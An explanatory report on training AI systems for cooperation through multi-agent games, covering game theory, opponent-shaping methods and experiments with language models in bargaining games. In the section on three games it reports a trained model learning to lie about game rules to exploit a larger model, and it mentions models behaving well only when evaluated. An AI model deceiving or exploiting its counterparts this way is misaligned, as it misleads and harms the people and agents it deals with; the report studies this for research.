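# Bargaining, Reputation, Trust Repair, Coalitions and Public Goods as Training Environments for Cooperative AI

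## Why train AI systems among other agents?

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems, and the people and organisations they act for, can reach outcomes that leave all of them better off. Developers train today's language models mostly on text, ratings of their answers and problems with checkable solutions. They then release the models among customers, competitors and other AI systems, all of whom react to what the models do. Some researchers want part of the training to happen in multiplayer games, where an agent must bargain, keep up a reputation, repair trust after a breach, form coalitions and contribute to goods that everyone shares.

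All five of these interactions appear in Agarwal's *Red Button, Blue Button* (2026), an essay that the San Francisco start-up Softmax published in April. Softmax began with ten people as both a research laboratory and a business, according to Core Memory's *Exclusive: Emmett Shear Is Back with Softmax*. It now runs multiplayer games for people and their coding agents, so it has a commercial interest in the essay's conclusion.

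### The argument from the button poll

Agarwal starts from a poll that spread on Twitter, in which everyone presses a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone lives; otherwise only those who pressed red live. Pressing red guarantees a person's own survival, but everyone survives only if all press red or a majority press blue. A blue majority is much easier to reach than unanimous red in a population where small children and trusting people will press blue anyway.

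People then put the poll to AI models. Models that answered quickly often leaned towards blue, while those that reasoned at length or had trained heavily on formal problems more often chose red and frequently cited dominance. One option dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the others do, and sometimes better. Agarwal attributes the pattern to how developers train the models.

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of human writing. Developers then train it to give answers that human raters, or other models standing in for them, score highly, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Agarwal argues that these two stages leave the model with social habits, such as protecting the vulnerable and standing by the group, which it applies without working out whether they fit the case. Agarwal acknowledges that the evidence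 for this step is thin. The essay's model comparisons are inconclusive because a model can take on different personas and small changes in wording change its answer. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde reports testing recent models in one-shot social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by defecting (acting to benefit oneself in a way that harms the group) though all do better if all cooperate. The models consistently defected, with or without reasoning, so the tests showed no sign of the cooperative habits Agarwal describes.

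Training on mathematics and code problems with verifiable answers teaches a model to strip away the story, find the formal structure and pick the best move. Agarwal loosely calls the resulting habit first-order optimisation, which means choosing the best action for oneself while holding the rest of the world fixed. The claim that this training causes the red answers is an interpretation, but it has some outside support. Tewolde cites two studies from 2025 in which reasoning models cooperated less or became free-riders. Deliberation may also have this effect without any such training. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) cites experiments suggesting that people contribute more to a common pool when they have to decide in a hurry.

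Agarwal's claim that neither kind of training rewards a model for reasoning about other reasoners is better supported, because it describes what developers do. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same description, in which models learn from a fixed body of text, then from a frozen model of human ratings, and developers then score them on tests that do not respond to them. It places multi-agent work "on the periphery" of the process that produces leading models. This is a position paper, but several of its authors work at Google DeepMind and know the practice firsthand.

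The last step of the argument is an analogy with coding. Models that had only read a lot of code could already help programmers, but their ability became robust only after developers trained them with executable feedback, where a program runs and either passes its tests or fails. Agarwal suggests that social ability may need an equivalent, and proposes calling it Reinforcement Learning from Social Evolution.

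The analogy with software testing is limited because an agent's score in a game depends on the other players, while a program's test results do not depend on what other programmers write. An agent can often raise its score by cheating the other players, so a high score is not reliable evidence of cooperation in the way that a passed test is evidence that code works. Agarwal recognizes this problem and says that the reward must not simply be for winning. The essay describes the behaviour to reward, which is staying in cooperative arrangements that last even when agents have incentives to break them, but it gives no way to compute that reward.

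The poll is also an odd foundation for an argument about selfishness, because nobody dies if everybody presses red. The most deaths occur when blue falls just short of half. As Agarwal says, a player most needs to know how the rest of the population decides. Reasoning about other people's decisions is a different skill from resisting temptation, and a training environment could teach one without the other.

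### Rewards, games and equilibria

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and tries again, many thousands of times. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has seen. In this report, the policy is usually a language model, whose behaviour depends on its numerical weights. The training algorithm adjusts those weights to make actions that led to high reward more likely.

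A training environment is a game or simulated task whose outcomes become rewards used to update an agent's weights. A benchmark may use the same game, but it only measures the agent and leaves its weights unchanged. Much of the evidence on cooperation among language models comes from benchmarks, so it shows how models behave but not what they would learn from training.

The standard model of a single learner is the Markov decision process, written (*S*, *A*, *P*, *R*, *γ*). *S* is the set of situations, *A* the set of actions, *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) the probability that action *a* in situation *s* leads to situation *s′*, *R* the reward, and *γ* a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. The model assumes that *P* and *R* stay the same whatever policy the agent adopts. Trivedi and colleagues point out that this assumption fails once other people or systems observe the policy *π*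 and adapt to it, since the agent then faces *P*<sub>π</sub>(*s′* | *s*, *a*), which differs from the *P* it trained on. The appropriate model is then a Markov game, in which several players change their policies in response to one another.

Games differ in how far the players' interests agree. In a two-player zero-sum game such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. In a game of pure common interest, whatever helps one player helps all. Mixed-motive games fall between these extremes. The players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, which raises questions of trust, deception and commitment. Dafoe and colleagues note that two-player games with two actions each come in 144 kinds when classified only by how the players rank the outcomes, and that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Machine-learning research had nonetheless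 focused more on pure conflict than economics had. By their count, about 10 to 15 per cent of the citations of multi-agent work in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers were to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics papers.

There is a technical reason for that preference. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. In a two-player zero-sum game, any equilibrium strategy is as good as any other, so a learner that finds one has solved the game. Mixed-motive games can have several equilibria, some far better for everyone than others. Some of these games have only a bad equilibrium.

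In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The game's only equilibrium is a bad one. In each cell of the payoff table, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting gives Row one more point whatever Column does, so it is the dominant strategy. The game is symmetric, so the same is true for Column. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0, but mutual cooperation is not, because a player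 who switches alone goes from 2 to 3.

The button poll has a different structure. For players who care about their own survival, unanimous red and unanimous blue are both equilibria, because nobody gains by switching alone. Training for the poll would mean teaching agents to settle on a good equilibrium together. A single prisoner's dilemma between players who care only about their own payoffs has no good equilibrium, so the game or the players have to change before agents can settle on one.

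### Ability and inclination

Arguments for multi-agent training often conflate the ability to cooperate with the inclination to cooperate. The ability consists of skills: predicting what a partner will do, working out what it wants, communicating, and making promises that others can believe. The inclination is the tendency to use those skills for joint benefit even when defecting would earn the agent more points. In the table above, a perfectly skilled player who cares only about its own points still defects. A player with plenty of goodwill but little skill scores 0 by cooperating with a partner who is plainly about to defect.

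Dafoe and colleagues focus almost entirely on agents' ability to cooperate. They take the agents' fundamental preferences as given and leave shaping them to alignment research, which tries to make an AI system want what its user or developer intends. They describe alignment as a vertical problem between a person and a machine, and cooperation as a horizontal problem between parties whose interests all deserve consideration. Solving alignment would not be enough to solve cooperation, because two agents that are each perfectly loyal to their own clients can still cause a negotiation to fail.

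More capable agents can also cooperate less. In a prisoner's dilemma that both players know will last ten rounds, both defect in the tenth because there are no later rounds in which defection could be punished. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Dafoe and colleagues observe that players who cannot follow this reasoning back to the first round, or who doubt that the other player can, may keep cooperating where better reasoners would defect from the start.

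The five interactions exercise the two in different proportions. Bargaining requires an agent to work out what the other side values and agree on a division before the chance of any gain is lost. Reputation requires it to treat its current partner well because strangers will later learn how it behaved, and to judge strangers by their own records. Trust repair involves restoring cooperation after a breach while still deterring the next one. In coalition formation, an agent has to choose partners and offer them terms good enough that they stay. Public goods test inclination most directly, since everyone benefits whether or not they have contributed.

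### From Axelrod's tournaments to training environments

Researchers have studied cooperation for decades by having programs play each other. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, whose book *The Evolution of Cooperation* appeared in 1984, ran tournaments in which computer programs played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. The tournaments made tit-for-tat famous, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Dafoe and colleagues attribute its success to the fact that it never defects first, retaliates against defection, forgives, and is easy for other players to understand.

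If one of two tit-for-tat players defects once by mistake, the two take turns punishing each other, and with the payoffs above each alternates between 3 and 0, an average of 1.5 a round. A patient player would do better to let one defection pass and go back to 2. For this reason, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, say that mutual tit-for-tat is not subgame-perfect, meaning that it does not remain an equilibrium after every possible history of play. Dafoe and colleagues list it as an example of a subgame-perfect strategy, but the payoffs here support Conitzer and Oesterheld's view. Trust repair therefore needs separate attention, because a rule that sustains cooperation very well can still recover badly from a single mistake.

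*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* added a programme for machine learning in 2020. Dafoe and colleagues called for training environments in which cooperative skills are crucial to success, hard enough to be worth learning, learnable and measurable. Softmax's central demand was therefore in print more than five years before the button essay. Conitzer and Oesterheld then asked how game theory must change when the players are software. A program can face a copy of itself or read its opponent's source code before it moves, and both allow kinds of cooperation that are rarely possible between people. They also stressed that most work on learning in games aims to find some equilibrium, with little attention to whether it is a good one.

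### Character, instructions and outside rules

It is reasonable to ask whether AI systems need to train among other agents, since developers already train models to be helpful, honest and considerate. They do this through RLHF and through Constitutional AI, in which a written list of principles guides the feedback. Trivedi and colleagues describe the argument that if a model can learn to ask clarifying questions and respect boundaries this way, it can also learn to cooperate without a society of agents. Character training also works directly on a model's inclinations, which training on a game score does not obviously do.

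Advocates of multi-agent training reply that behaving well towards a fixed set of raters is different from behaving well among parties who adapt. Users change what they ask for, competitors look for weaknesses, and a model may behave well because it is being evaluated. This is a gap in the case for character training, but multi-agent training may not close it, since an agent can learn to satisfy a game's scoring rule just as it can learn to satisfy a rater.

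Conitzer and Oesterheld make a sharper argument with an example. Two agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses a quality from 0 to 7. The lower choice sets the quality of the service. Each agent's payoff is that quality, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower number or 2 if they tied. When both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, the other then does better by dropping to 5, and the undercutting continues until both choose 0 and get 2. That is the only equilibrium, although both agents want nearly what the public wants. Adding more quality levels can bring the agents as close to perfect alignment as desired, and the result still holds. Agents that cared only about quality would have no reason to undercut each other, so the example does not rule out perfect character training as a solution. Such training is less likely to be enough in the ordinary commercial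 case, where each agent faithfully serves a different client and the small conflict is between the clients.

Softmax's *Align to flourish* rejects training by rules, which it calls hierarchical alignment. It argues that obedience to a rule or a person works only until the rule or the person is wrong, which becomes more likely as the system grows more capable than its overseers. Its preferred model is the cells of a body, which take on different roles but share the goal of keeping the body healthy. This comparison makes the proposal look more promising than it is, because cells in one body carry nearly the same genes, which gives them a common interest that agents working for rival firms do not have.

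Instructions take fewer resources than either kind of training. Tewolde grants that prompting a model to act for the common good can help, as can fine-tuning on moral decisions, where model providers and users choose to adopt these methods. But he argues that nobody can assume every participant in an open market will do so, or that an instruction to sacrifice one's own payoff will survive stronger pressure to optimise. He would therefore rather change the rules of the game. In his experiments, six language models played mixed-motive games scored on a scale where 0 is universal defection and 1 is full cooperation. They averaged 0.072 without any supporting rule. When they could sign contracts that moved payoffs between players according to what each had done, the average rose to 0.801 without any retraining.

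This approach is the most serious challenge to the case for multi-agent training because it gets agents to cooperate even when they have no special inclination to. But it requires somebody with the power to set and enforce the rules. A marketplace operator has that power, but two agents meeting by email may not. The agents' ability also still matters. Tewolde proves that reputation can, in theory, support cooperation as well as contracts can, yet the same models did much worse with reputation, perhaps because they had to interpret other players' histories and decide what these implied. Practice might improve that skill.

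Trivedi and colleagues doubt that more capable models will pick up social reasoning unaided, as one more prediction problem, because the parties a model predicts are also predicting the model. They cite a 2025 study by Akata and colleagues in which language models retaliated without forgiveness in repeated dilemmas and failed at simple coordination. Newer models have since replaced the ones in that study, so it settles little about current systems. A better test would give some copies of one model character training, others practice with adaptive partners, and others a set of enforceable contracts, then compare how all the copies behave with partners they had never met. None of the works discussed here reports such a test. Putting learners together also does not produce cooperation by itself. In experiments that Conitzer and Oesterheld cite, standard learning algorithms playing repeated games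 settled on mutual defection.

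## What does reward training do to cooperation when the other players are learning too?

The standard learning algorithms ended in mutual defection because each raised its own reward without accounting for the other's learning. In the previous section's prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns one point more than cooperating whatever the partner does, so every update makes defection more likely for both learners. If they start by choosing at random, they average 1.5 points a round at first, but only 1 point once both defect.

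Researchers call a learner naive if it treats the other player as fixed. Each update suits the partner's most recent behavior but ignores how the partner will change in response.

Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile, because a partner can return a favour in the next round. But a naive learner discovers this only if its partner already reciprocates. An untrained partner acts more or less at random, so defecting against it brings an immediate gain without a later penalty. Both players therefore first learn to defect, and reciprocating with a constant defector earns nothing extra. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) points out that giving the players a memory does not solve this problem, since constant defection remains an equilibrium and can attract learners more strongly than the cooperative equilibria.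 In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), naive learners still learned to defect with high probability in an endlessly repeated dilemma when given the exact gradient of their long-run reward, so noise in the training does not explain the defection.

Unlike those small learners, which started from scratch, a language model has been trained on text about promises, favours and grudges before it plays its first game. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train two copies of a two-billion-parameter Gemma model against each other in 20-round prisoner's dilemmas. The copies converged on mutual defection, which has a payoff of 1.

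### Three games for language models

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) ran the broader test in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They trained open Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with four to eight billion parameters by self-play, in which an agent plays copies of itself. They used a multi-agent version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task, and trained each agent to maximise its own points in two-player games of ten rounds.

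The first game was the prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got 0. The game was probably in the models' training data, so the researchers removed its name and called the moves A and B.

In the second game, Split No-Comm, the players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player. Both players can see all the values, and at least one kind is worth more to one of them than to the other. The players simultaneously state how many of each kind they want to keep.

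The third game, Trust-and-Split, has only coins but lets the players talk. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the player with the losing hand. Each player sends one free-form message, then both make their claims. Both see the hands and claims before the next round, so a player can lie about its hand, but the other will find out.

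Both splitting games use the same rule. If there are *q* items and the players claim *a* and *b*, the first receives *qa* / max(*q*, *a* + *b*). Players get what they claim if the claims total no more than *q*. Otherwise, the items are divided in proportion to the claims. In Trust-and-Split with ten coins, if both players claim all ten, each gets five, worth 50 points to the high-value player and 5 to the other. If the low-value player instead claims nothing, the payoffs are 100 and 0. Over two rounds with the roles swapped, each player earns 55 in total if both always claim everything, but 100 if the low-value player claims nothing each round.

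In Trust-and-Split, the low-value player gives up 5 points by yielding, and its partner gains 50. That is a much better exchange than in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 points and the partner gains 3. Ordinary training still failed to secure this gain, and greedy agents averaged 27.5 points a round, the average of 5 and 50, when 50 was available.

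Piche and colleagues found that the models ended up playing greedily in every game and model family. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models began above the greedy payoff and drifted down to it. In the splitting games, the Qwen models did better for a while before collapsing, while the Llama and Gemma models started low and went straight to greedy play. In Split No-Comm, the agents learned to claim the maximum of every item, even those they valued less. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins.

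They had little reason to lie to a partner that would claim everything regardless of what it heard, but lying worked against a more trusting partner. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI. The learner did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to win at the larger model's expense, and the gap kept growing. Sometimes it misstated the rules of rock-paper-scissors. For example, when it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to it and GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and used its reasoning to calculate the split.

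The same method worked on GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, after about 150 steps, although cost limited that test to a single run. Both victims were using low reasoning effort and could not learn from their losses over training, so the experiment is weak evidence about how easily a current leading model would fall for the trick. It is better evidence about the learner, which learned to deceive by following its reward, without being told to.

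### Rewarding the total

The simplest remedy is to reward each agent with the sum of both players' points. In the prisoner's dilemma used by Piche and colleagues, mutual cooperation then scores 6, one-sided defection 5 and mutual defection 2, so cooperation is the best move whatever the partner does. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained on the sum reached 49.9 points each out of a possible 50.

A selfish partner can exploit such agents because the summed reward favours cooperating even with someone who never cooperates back. Against a defector, cooperating produces a total of 5 and defecting only 2. Punishment could in principle raise the total later by changing the partner's behaviour. But during self-play the partner receives the same summed reward and never needs punishing, so the agent never learns to punish.

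When Piche and colleagues paired the summed-reward agents with greedy ones in Trust-and-Split, the summed-reward agents' score fell to 17.5 points, while the greedy agents scored 50.6. Under the split rule, a player that claimed everything with a winning hand and nothing with a losing one would have averaged 25 against a partner that always claimed everything, so the summed-reward agents gave away even more than that player would have. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues had found the same weakness with small networks in an earlier version of the game. Their summed-reward agents did well together but did not retaliate when others exploited them.

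Summed rewards can still suit a company that controls every agent in a closed system, since no selfish outsider can enter. In an open market, the same training would make its agents easy for selfish outsiders to exploit.

### Rewarding moral conduct

A second remedy is to write a moral principle into the reward. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) fine-tuned a small Gemma model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards based on two ethical traditions. The utilitarian reward is the sum of the players' payoffs, so it has the weakness just described. The deontological reward, based on duty, penalises an agent for defecting against a partner who has just cooperated.

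The duty-based version leaves more room for self-defence because it penalises defecting against a cooperator but not against a defector. With the payoffs in the previous section's table, any penalty above 1 point makes cooperation the better immediate response to a cooperator. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) draws a general warning from earlier studies that moral training makes models easy to exploit. That warning therefore applies more to some moral rewards than to others.

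The duty-based reward also requires someone to define defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is a labelled move. In Trust-and-Split, claiming all ten coins is cooperative for the player with the winning hand and greedy for the other, and either claim can follow a truthful message. Real negotiations are even harder to label. Moral rewards do have one practical advantage over the third remedy, opponent shaping, because the penalty depends only on what the players did, so nobody has to know the partner's rewards.

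Lerer and Peysakhovich proposed an answer to the labelling problem in 2017. They used self-play to train two policies, a selfish one on each player's own reward and a cooperative one on the sum of the players' rewards. During play, the agent counts any gain its partner makes by departing from the cooperative policy as defection, whatever moves produced it. It estimates these gains and keeps a running total. When the total passes a threshold, the agent plays selfishly for just long enough for the partner to lose more than it gained, then returns to cooperation.

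This scheme works as tit-for-tat for games without labelled moves, but the reciprocity is hand-coded. It also assumes that cooperation means maximising the sum of payoffs, and that any two cooperative policies are compatible and divide the gains in the same way, although bargainers often disagree about how to divide them.

### Shaping the other learner

Opponent shaping is meant to produce reciprocity through the learning rule itself. Each agent still pursues its own reward, but its training accounts for how its actions change what the other agent learns. "Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" (Foerster et al.) introduced the idea with a method called LOLA.

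Let *θ*<sub>1</sub> and *θ*<sub>2</sub> be the two agents' weights, and *V*<sub>1</sub> and *V*<sub>2</sub> their expected long-run rewards. A naive learner adjusts *θ*<sub>1</sub> to raise *V*<sub>1</sub>(*θ*<sub>1</sub>, *θ*<sub>2</sub>). A LOLA learner imagines the partner's next training step, Δ*θ*<sub>2</sub> = *η*∇<sub>2</sub>*V*<sub>2</sub>, where *η* is the partner's step size and ∇<sub>2</sub> is the gradient with respect to the partner's weights. It then raises *V*<sub>1</sub>(*θ*<sub>1</sub>, *θ*<sub>2</sub> + Δ*θ*<sub>2</sub>), its reward after the partner has learned. This adds one term to the ordinary gradient:

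*η* (∇<sub>2</sub>*V*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>T</sup> ∇<sub>1</sub>∇<sub>2</sub>*V*<sub>2</sub>

The factor ∇<sub>2</sub>*V*<sub>1</sub> measures how much changes in the partner would help the agent, and ∇<sub>1</sub>∇<sub>2</sub>*V*<sub>2</sub> measures how the agent's weights alter the direction in which the partner learns. Together they push the agent towards behaviour that teaches the partner to act in ways that help the agent.

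In Foerster and colleagues' experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, naive learners ended up defecting against each other, while pairs of LOLA learners learned tit-for-tat without being programmed to play it. An agent facing a naive learner also did better by switching to LOLA, so selfish developers would have a reason to adopt it.

LOLA has two main problems. The first is that it assumes the partner is naive, which is false when both players use LOLA. Each agent then acts as though the other will give way, which *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) identifies as the root of LOLA's failures to converge. *COLA* (2022) set out to repair the inconsistency. The second problem is the amount of computation. LOLA's added term involves every pairing of one agent's weights with the other's, so the computation grows with the square of the number of weights. Piche and colleagues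 rule LOLA out for language models for this reason. Two models of seven billion weights have about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> pairs.

*LOQA* (2024) came between LOLA and the version that Piche and colleagues used. It drops LOLA's imagined training step and assumes only that the partner tends to choose actions with higher value to itself, so an agent can influence the partner by changing what those actions are worth. Duque and colleagues reduced this idea to a small change in the ordinary update and called the method Advantage Alignment.

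The advantage of an action is how much better it turns out for a player than that player's average from the same situation. Ordinary policy-gradient training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Write *A*<sub>t</sub> for the agent's own advantage in round *t* and *B*<sub>t</sub> for its partner's. Advantage Alignment replaces *A*<sub>t</sub> with

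*A*<sub>t</sub> + *βγB*<sub>t</sub> (*γA*<sub>t−1</sub> + *γ*<sup>2</sup>*A*<sub>t−2</sub> + …)

Here *γ* is the discount factor and *β* sets the strength of the shaping. The bracket adds up how well recent rounds went for the agent, with the latest counting most. This sum is multiplied by how well the present round goes for the partner, because a favour now raises the value to the partner of its own earlier moves. If those moves helped the agent, the shaping encourages the agent to make them worthwhile for the partner.

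Suppose *γ* is 0.9 and *β* is 1, and the agent considers a favour that leaves it 0.2 worse off and its partner 1 better off. If there was one earlier round and it went well for the agent, with an advantage of +1, the update is −0.2 + 0.9 × 1 × 0.9 = +0.61, so training makes the favour more likely despite the loss. If the earlier round went badly, with an advantage of −1, the update is −0.2 − 0.81 = −1.01, and training makes the favour much less likely. An ordinary learner would have used −0.2 in both cases. Training also makes punishment more likely after the bad round, because an action that leaves the agent 0.2 worse off and its partner 1 worse off gets an update of +0.61.

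The agent treats a good outcome for itself as a kindness and a bad one as an injury, since the formula has no term for fairness or good intentions. Duque and colleagues also prove that the extra term vanishes when the players are already at an equilibrium. They present this as a sign of stability, but permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium too, so the method does nothing to move a pair that has already settled there. Starting from a language model with some cooperative habits may therefore matter a great deal.

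### What the shaped agents earned

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with Advantage Alignment in eight separate runs per game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with one another and with constant cooperators. Against a constant defector, they lost the first round and then defected. The table gives average points per round in the other two games, Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split. The greedy and cooperative players in Split No-Comm follow fixed rules, while those in Trust-and-Split are agents trained on their own points and on summed points, respectively. Where two figures appear, the first is for the player named first.

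| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible for both | 127.5 each | 50 each |
| Greedy with greedy | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperator against greedy | 68.3 to 141.7 | 17.5 to 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment against greedy | 82.0 to 86.5 | 26.2 to 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment against cooperator | 134 to 102.7 | 44.9 to 37.1 |

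On average, the shaped agents recovered much of what greedy training had lost and gave greedy partners only a small advantage. But in each splitting game, the agents in two of the eight runs ended up simply greedy. If those two runs earned 27.5 in Trust-and-Split, the other six must have averaged about 46, close to the maximum. A developer using this method can expect most runs to work well and some to fail outright.

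The failed runs also affect the last row, where the shaped agents appear to exploit unconditional cooperators. If the agents in the two failed Trust-and-Split runs treated cooperators as ordinary greedy agents did, the shaped agents in the other six runs scored about the same as their partners, roughly 43 points to 44. The same calculation for Split No-Comm still leaves a gap of about 131 to 114. We would expect the method to produce agents that exploit someone who never retaliates, because they cooperate only where it increases their own reward. They have gained the ability to cooperate but not necessarily the inclination, as the previous section used those terms.

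In the most convincing test, Piche and colleagues reversed the GPT-OSS-120B experiment by freezing the shaped agents and training new greedy learners against them in Trust-and-Split. The learners failed to find a profitable deception and ended up cooperating because that was their best response. Prompting the same base model to play tit-for-tat was less effective. It imitated the strategy fairly well in the prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate reliably in either splitting game.

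An agent can also use shaping to exploit its partner. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained one Gemma agent to influence another that kept learning naively. The naive agent updated its weights after every 20-round game, while the shaper updated only after five games, so it could learn from how its partner had changed. In the prisoner's dilemma and two other competitive games, the shaper led its partner into outcomes that favoured the shaper. In games with a larger common interest, the shaper led both agents to better results. Advantage Alignment produces cooperation when both sides can shape each other or when one side reliably reciprocates. A developer who gives the technique to one agent in a market of naive learners may be helping that agent exploit the others.

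Evidence with more than two players comes mostly from small networks. Duque and colleagues tried the method in Commons Harvest, where seven agents pick apples that stop growing back if the players strip a patch bare. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a trained exploiter scores 1, their agents scored 1.63 and the next best method scored 0.94. The team chose the best of ten training runs for this comparison, so a typical run would probably score lower.

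For games with more than two players, the formula in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), from the same Montreal group, multiplies each other player's advantage by the agent's own past results and adds up the products. If one of six other players has harmed the agent, the formula can turn the agent against all six, because the agent's past results do not show who caused them. This problem does not arise in two-player games, where there is only one other player.

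### Credit, partners and cost

Calculating an action's advantage requires a baseline to compare it with. GRPO normally gives a model the same prompt several times and subtracts the average reward from each response's reward. This doesn't work in a long game, because every later prompt contains the whole conversation so far, and conversations differ from game to game. Sampling several alternatives at every turn would take too much compute.

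Piche and colleagues instead start a group of games from the same random seed, so that every game deals the same hands in the same order. For each round, they take an agent's return from that round onwards and subtract the average return over the same rounds in the other games. Without this group baseline, Trust-and-Split agents scored 27.0 points instead of 41.3 in a smaller test with three runs. Sharing the seed is especially important for Advantage Alignment. A winning hand earns far more than a losing one whatever the partner does, and if that luck entered the record of past rounds, the agent would learn to repay its partner for luck.

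Credit assignment is still coarse, because every word an agent produces in a turn receives the same score. Training therefore raises or lowers the probability of useful and idle sentences in that turn together.

An agent that always plays its latest self can also forget how to deal with earlier versions. Piche and colleagues therefore kept a buffer of past agents and drew the opponent from it in half of the games. Each past agent is a small set of added weights on the same base model, so storing many of them takes little memory. Without the buffer, the Split No-Comm agents fell from 111.4 to 82.7, the greedy level. In Trust-and-Split, removing it made no clear difference. The buffer alone did not prevent greedy play, since all three test runs in every game turned greedy when the researchers kept it but set *β* to zero.

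Raising *β* too far creates a different problem, because agents could increase the shaping term by making their own results worse. The term multiplies two advantages, so it is positive when both are negative. Piche and colleagues chose the smallest value that reliably moved training away from greed, which was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split.

Conversation adds the most training time. One run on a single H100, a data-centre processor, takes about 6 hours for the prisoner's dilemma, 12 for Split No-Comm and 48 for Trust-and-Split. Advantage Alignment takes about as long as ordinary GRPO, so the shaping itself adds almost no time. Piche and colleagues limited Trust-and-Split to one kind of item and one message per player because training on longer negotiations took too much compute. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*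 (2026) describes the same problem in buyer-seller bargaining, where the growing transcript can overflow the model's context during training. The reward there must also balance correct formatting with deal quality, since an agent can follow the negotiation format perfectly while accepting terrible deals.

Some failures in these experiments may be due more to software than to strategy. In the runs that performed poorly, the probabilities the model assigned to its words while playing drifted from those the training program calculated. The updates became unreliable, and the model began to break the required format. When the researchers applied their Qwen settings to Olmo 3, another seven-billion-parameter model, without retuning them, all three runs degenerated into malformed text. The positive results with language models therefore come from a single model family.

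Advantage Alignment also requires the partner's rewards during training, though not afterwards. A laboratory that runs both sides of a simulated game has access to these rewards. If two competing companies had agents that learned from real dealings with each other, the companies would have to share their objectives or estimate each other's from behaviour. A company that gained from being misread would have reason to hide its objectives.

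### Is explicit shaping necessary?

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (2026) have since argued, in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, that the special term is unnecessary. They trained small sequence models, which predict the next item in a series much as language models do, to play a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Each agent maximised its own reward and had no access to its partner's. It played half of its games against another learner and half against a simple program that cooperated with a randomly chosen probability for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had. The learners came to cooperate with each other under two algorithms and across ten runs.

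The cooperation comes from mutual extortion. An agent that plays varied partners has to work out during the game whom it is facing and adapt. This leaves it open to extortion, in which the other player makes cooperation the victim's best choice while keeping more of the gains. Weis and colleagues tested this in stages. They first froze an adaptive agent and trained a second agent against it, and the second learned to extort the first. They then had two extortionists play each other while both kept learning, and each pushed the other towards cooperation.

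Cooperation collapsed when the researchers removed the random programs, and also when they told the agents who their partners were. Agents that know their partner in advance don't need to work it out during play, which removes the opportunity for influence that this process creates. This result is a concern for designers who plan to label agents with identities so that they can earn reputations.

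When Piche and colleagues kept the buffer but switched off the shaping term, their agents still trained against a mixture of partners, yet they became greedy. The two results are compatible, because a buffer of an agent's own past versions contains far less variety than a pool of random strategies. If all the past versions are drifting towards greed, an agent gains little by learning to tell them apart. A direct comparison would require training language models in Trust-and-Split against deliberately varied partners with *β* at zero. Until someone runs it, the evidence for doing without the shaping term comes from small models and a game with two moves, where a hundred random programs can cover most of the ways a partner might behave. Building that variety is much harder when partners can also talk.

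## Which rules make cooperation worth learning?

Opponent shaping and varied partners change how an agent learns, but a designer can also change the game. An agent trained to maximize its own score learns what the rules reward, and a one-shot prisoner's dilemma rewards defection however good the learning algorithm is.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four rule changes that can give even a selfish player a reason to cooperate. Players can meet repeatedly with no known last round, see a record of each other's past conduct, let a mediator choose their move, or sign contracts that attach payments to actions. The first section's scores with and without contracts come from this benchmark.

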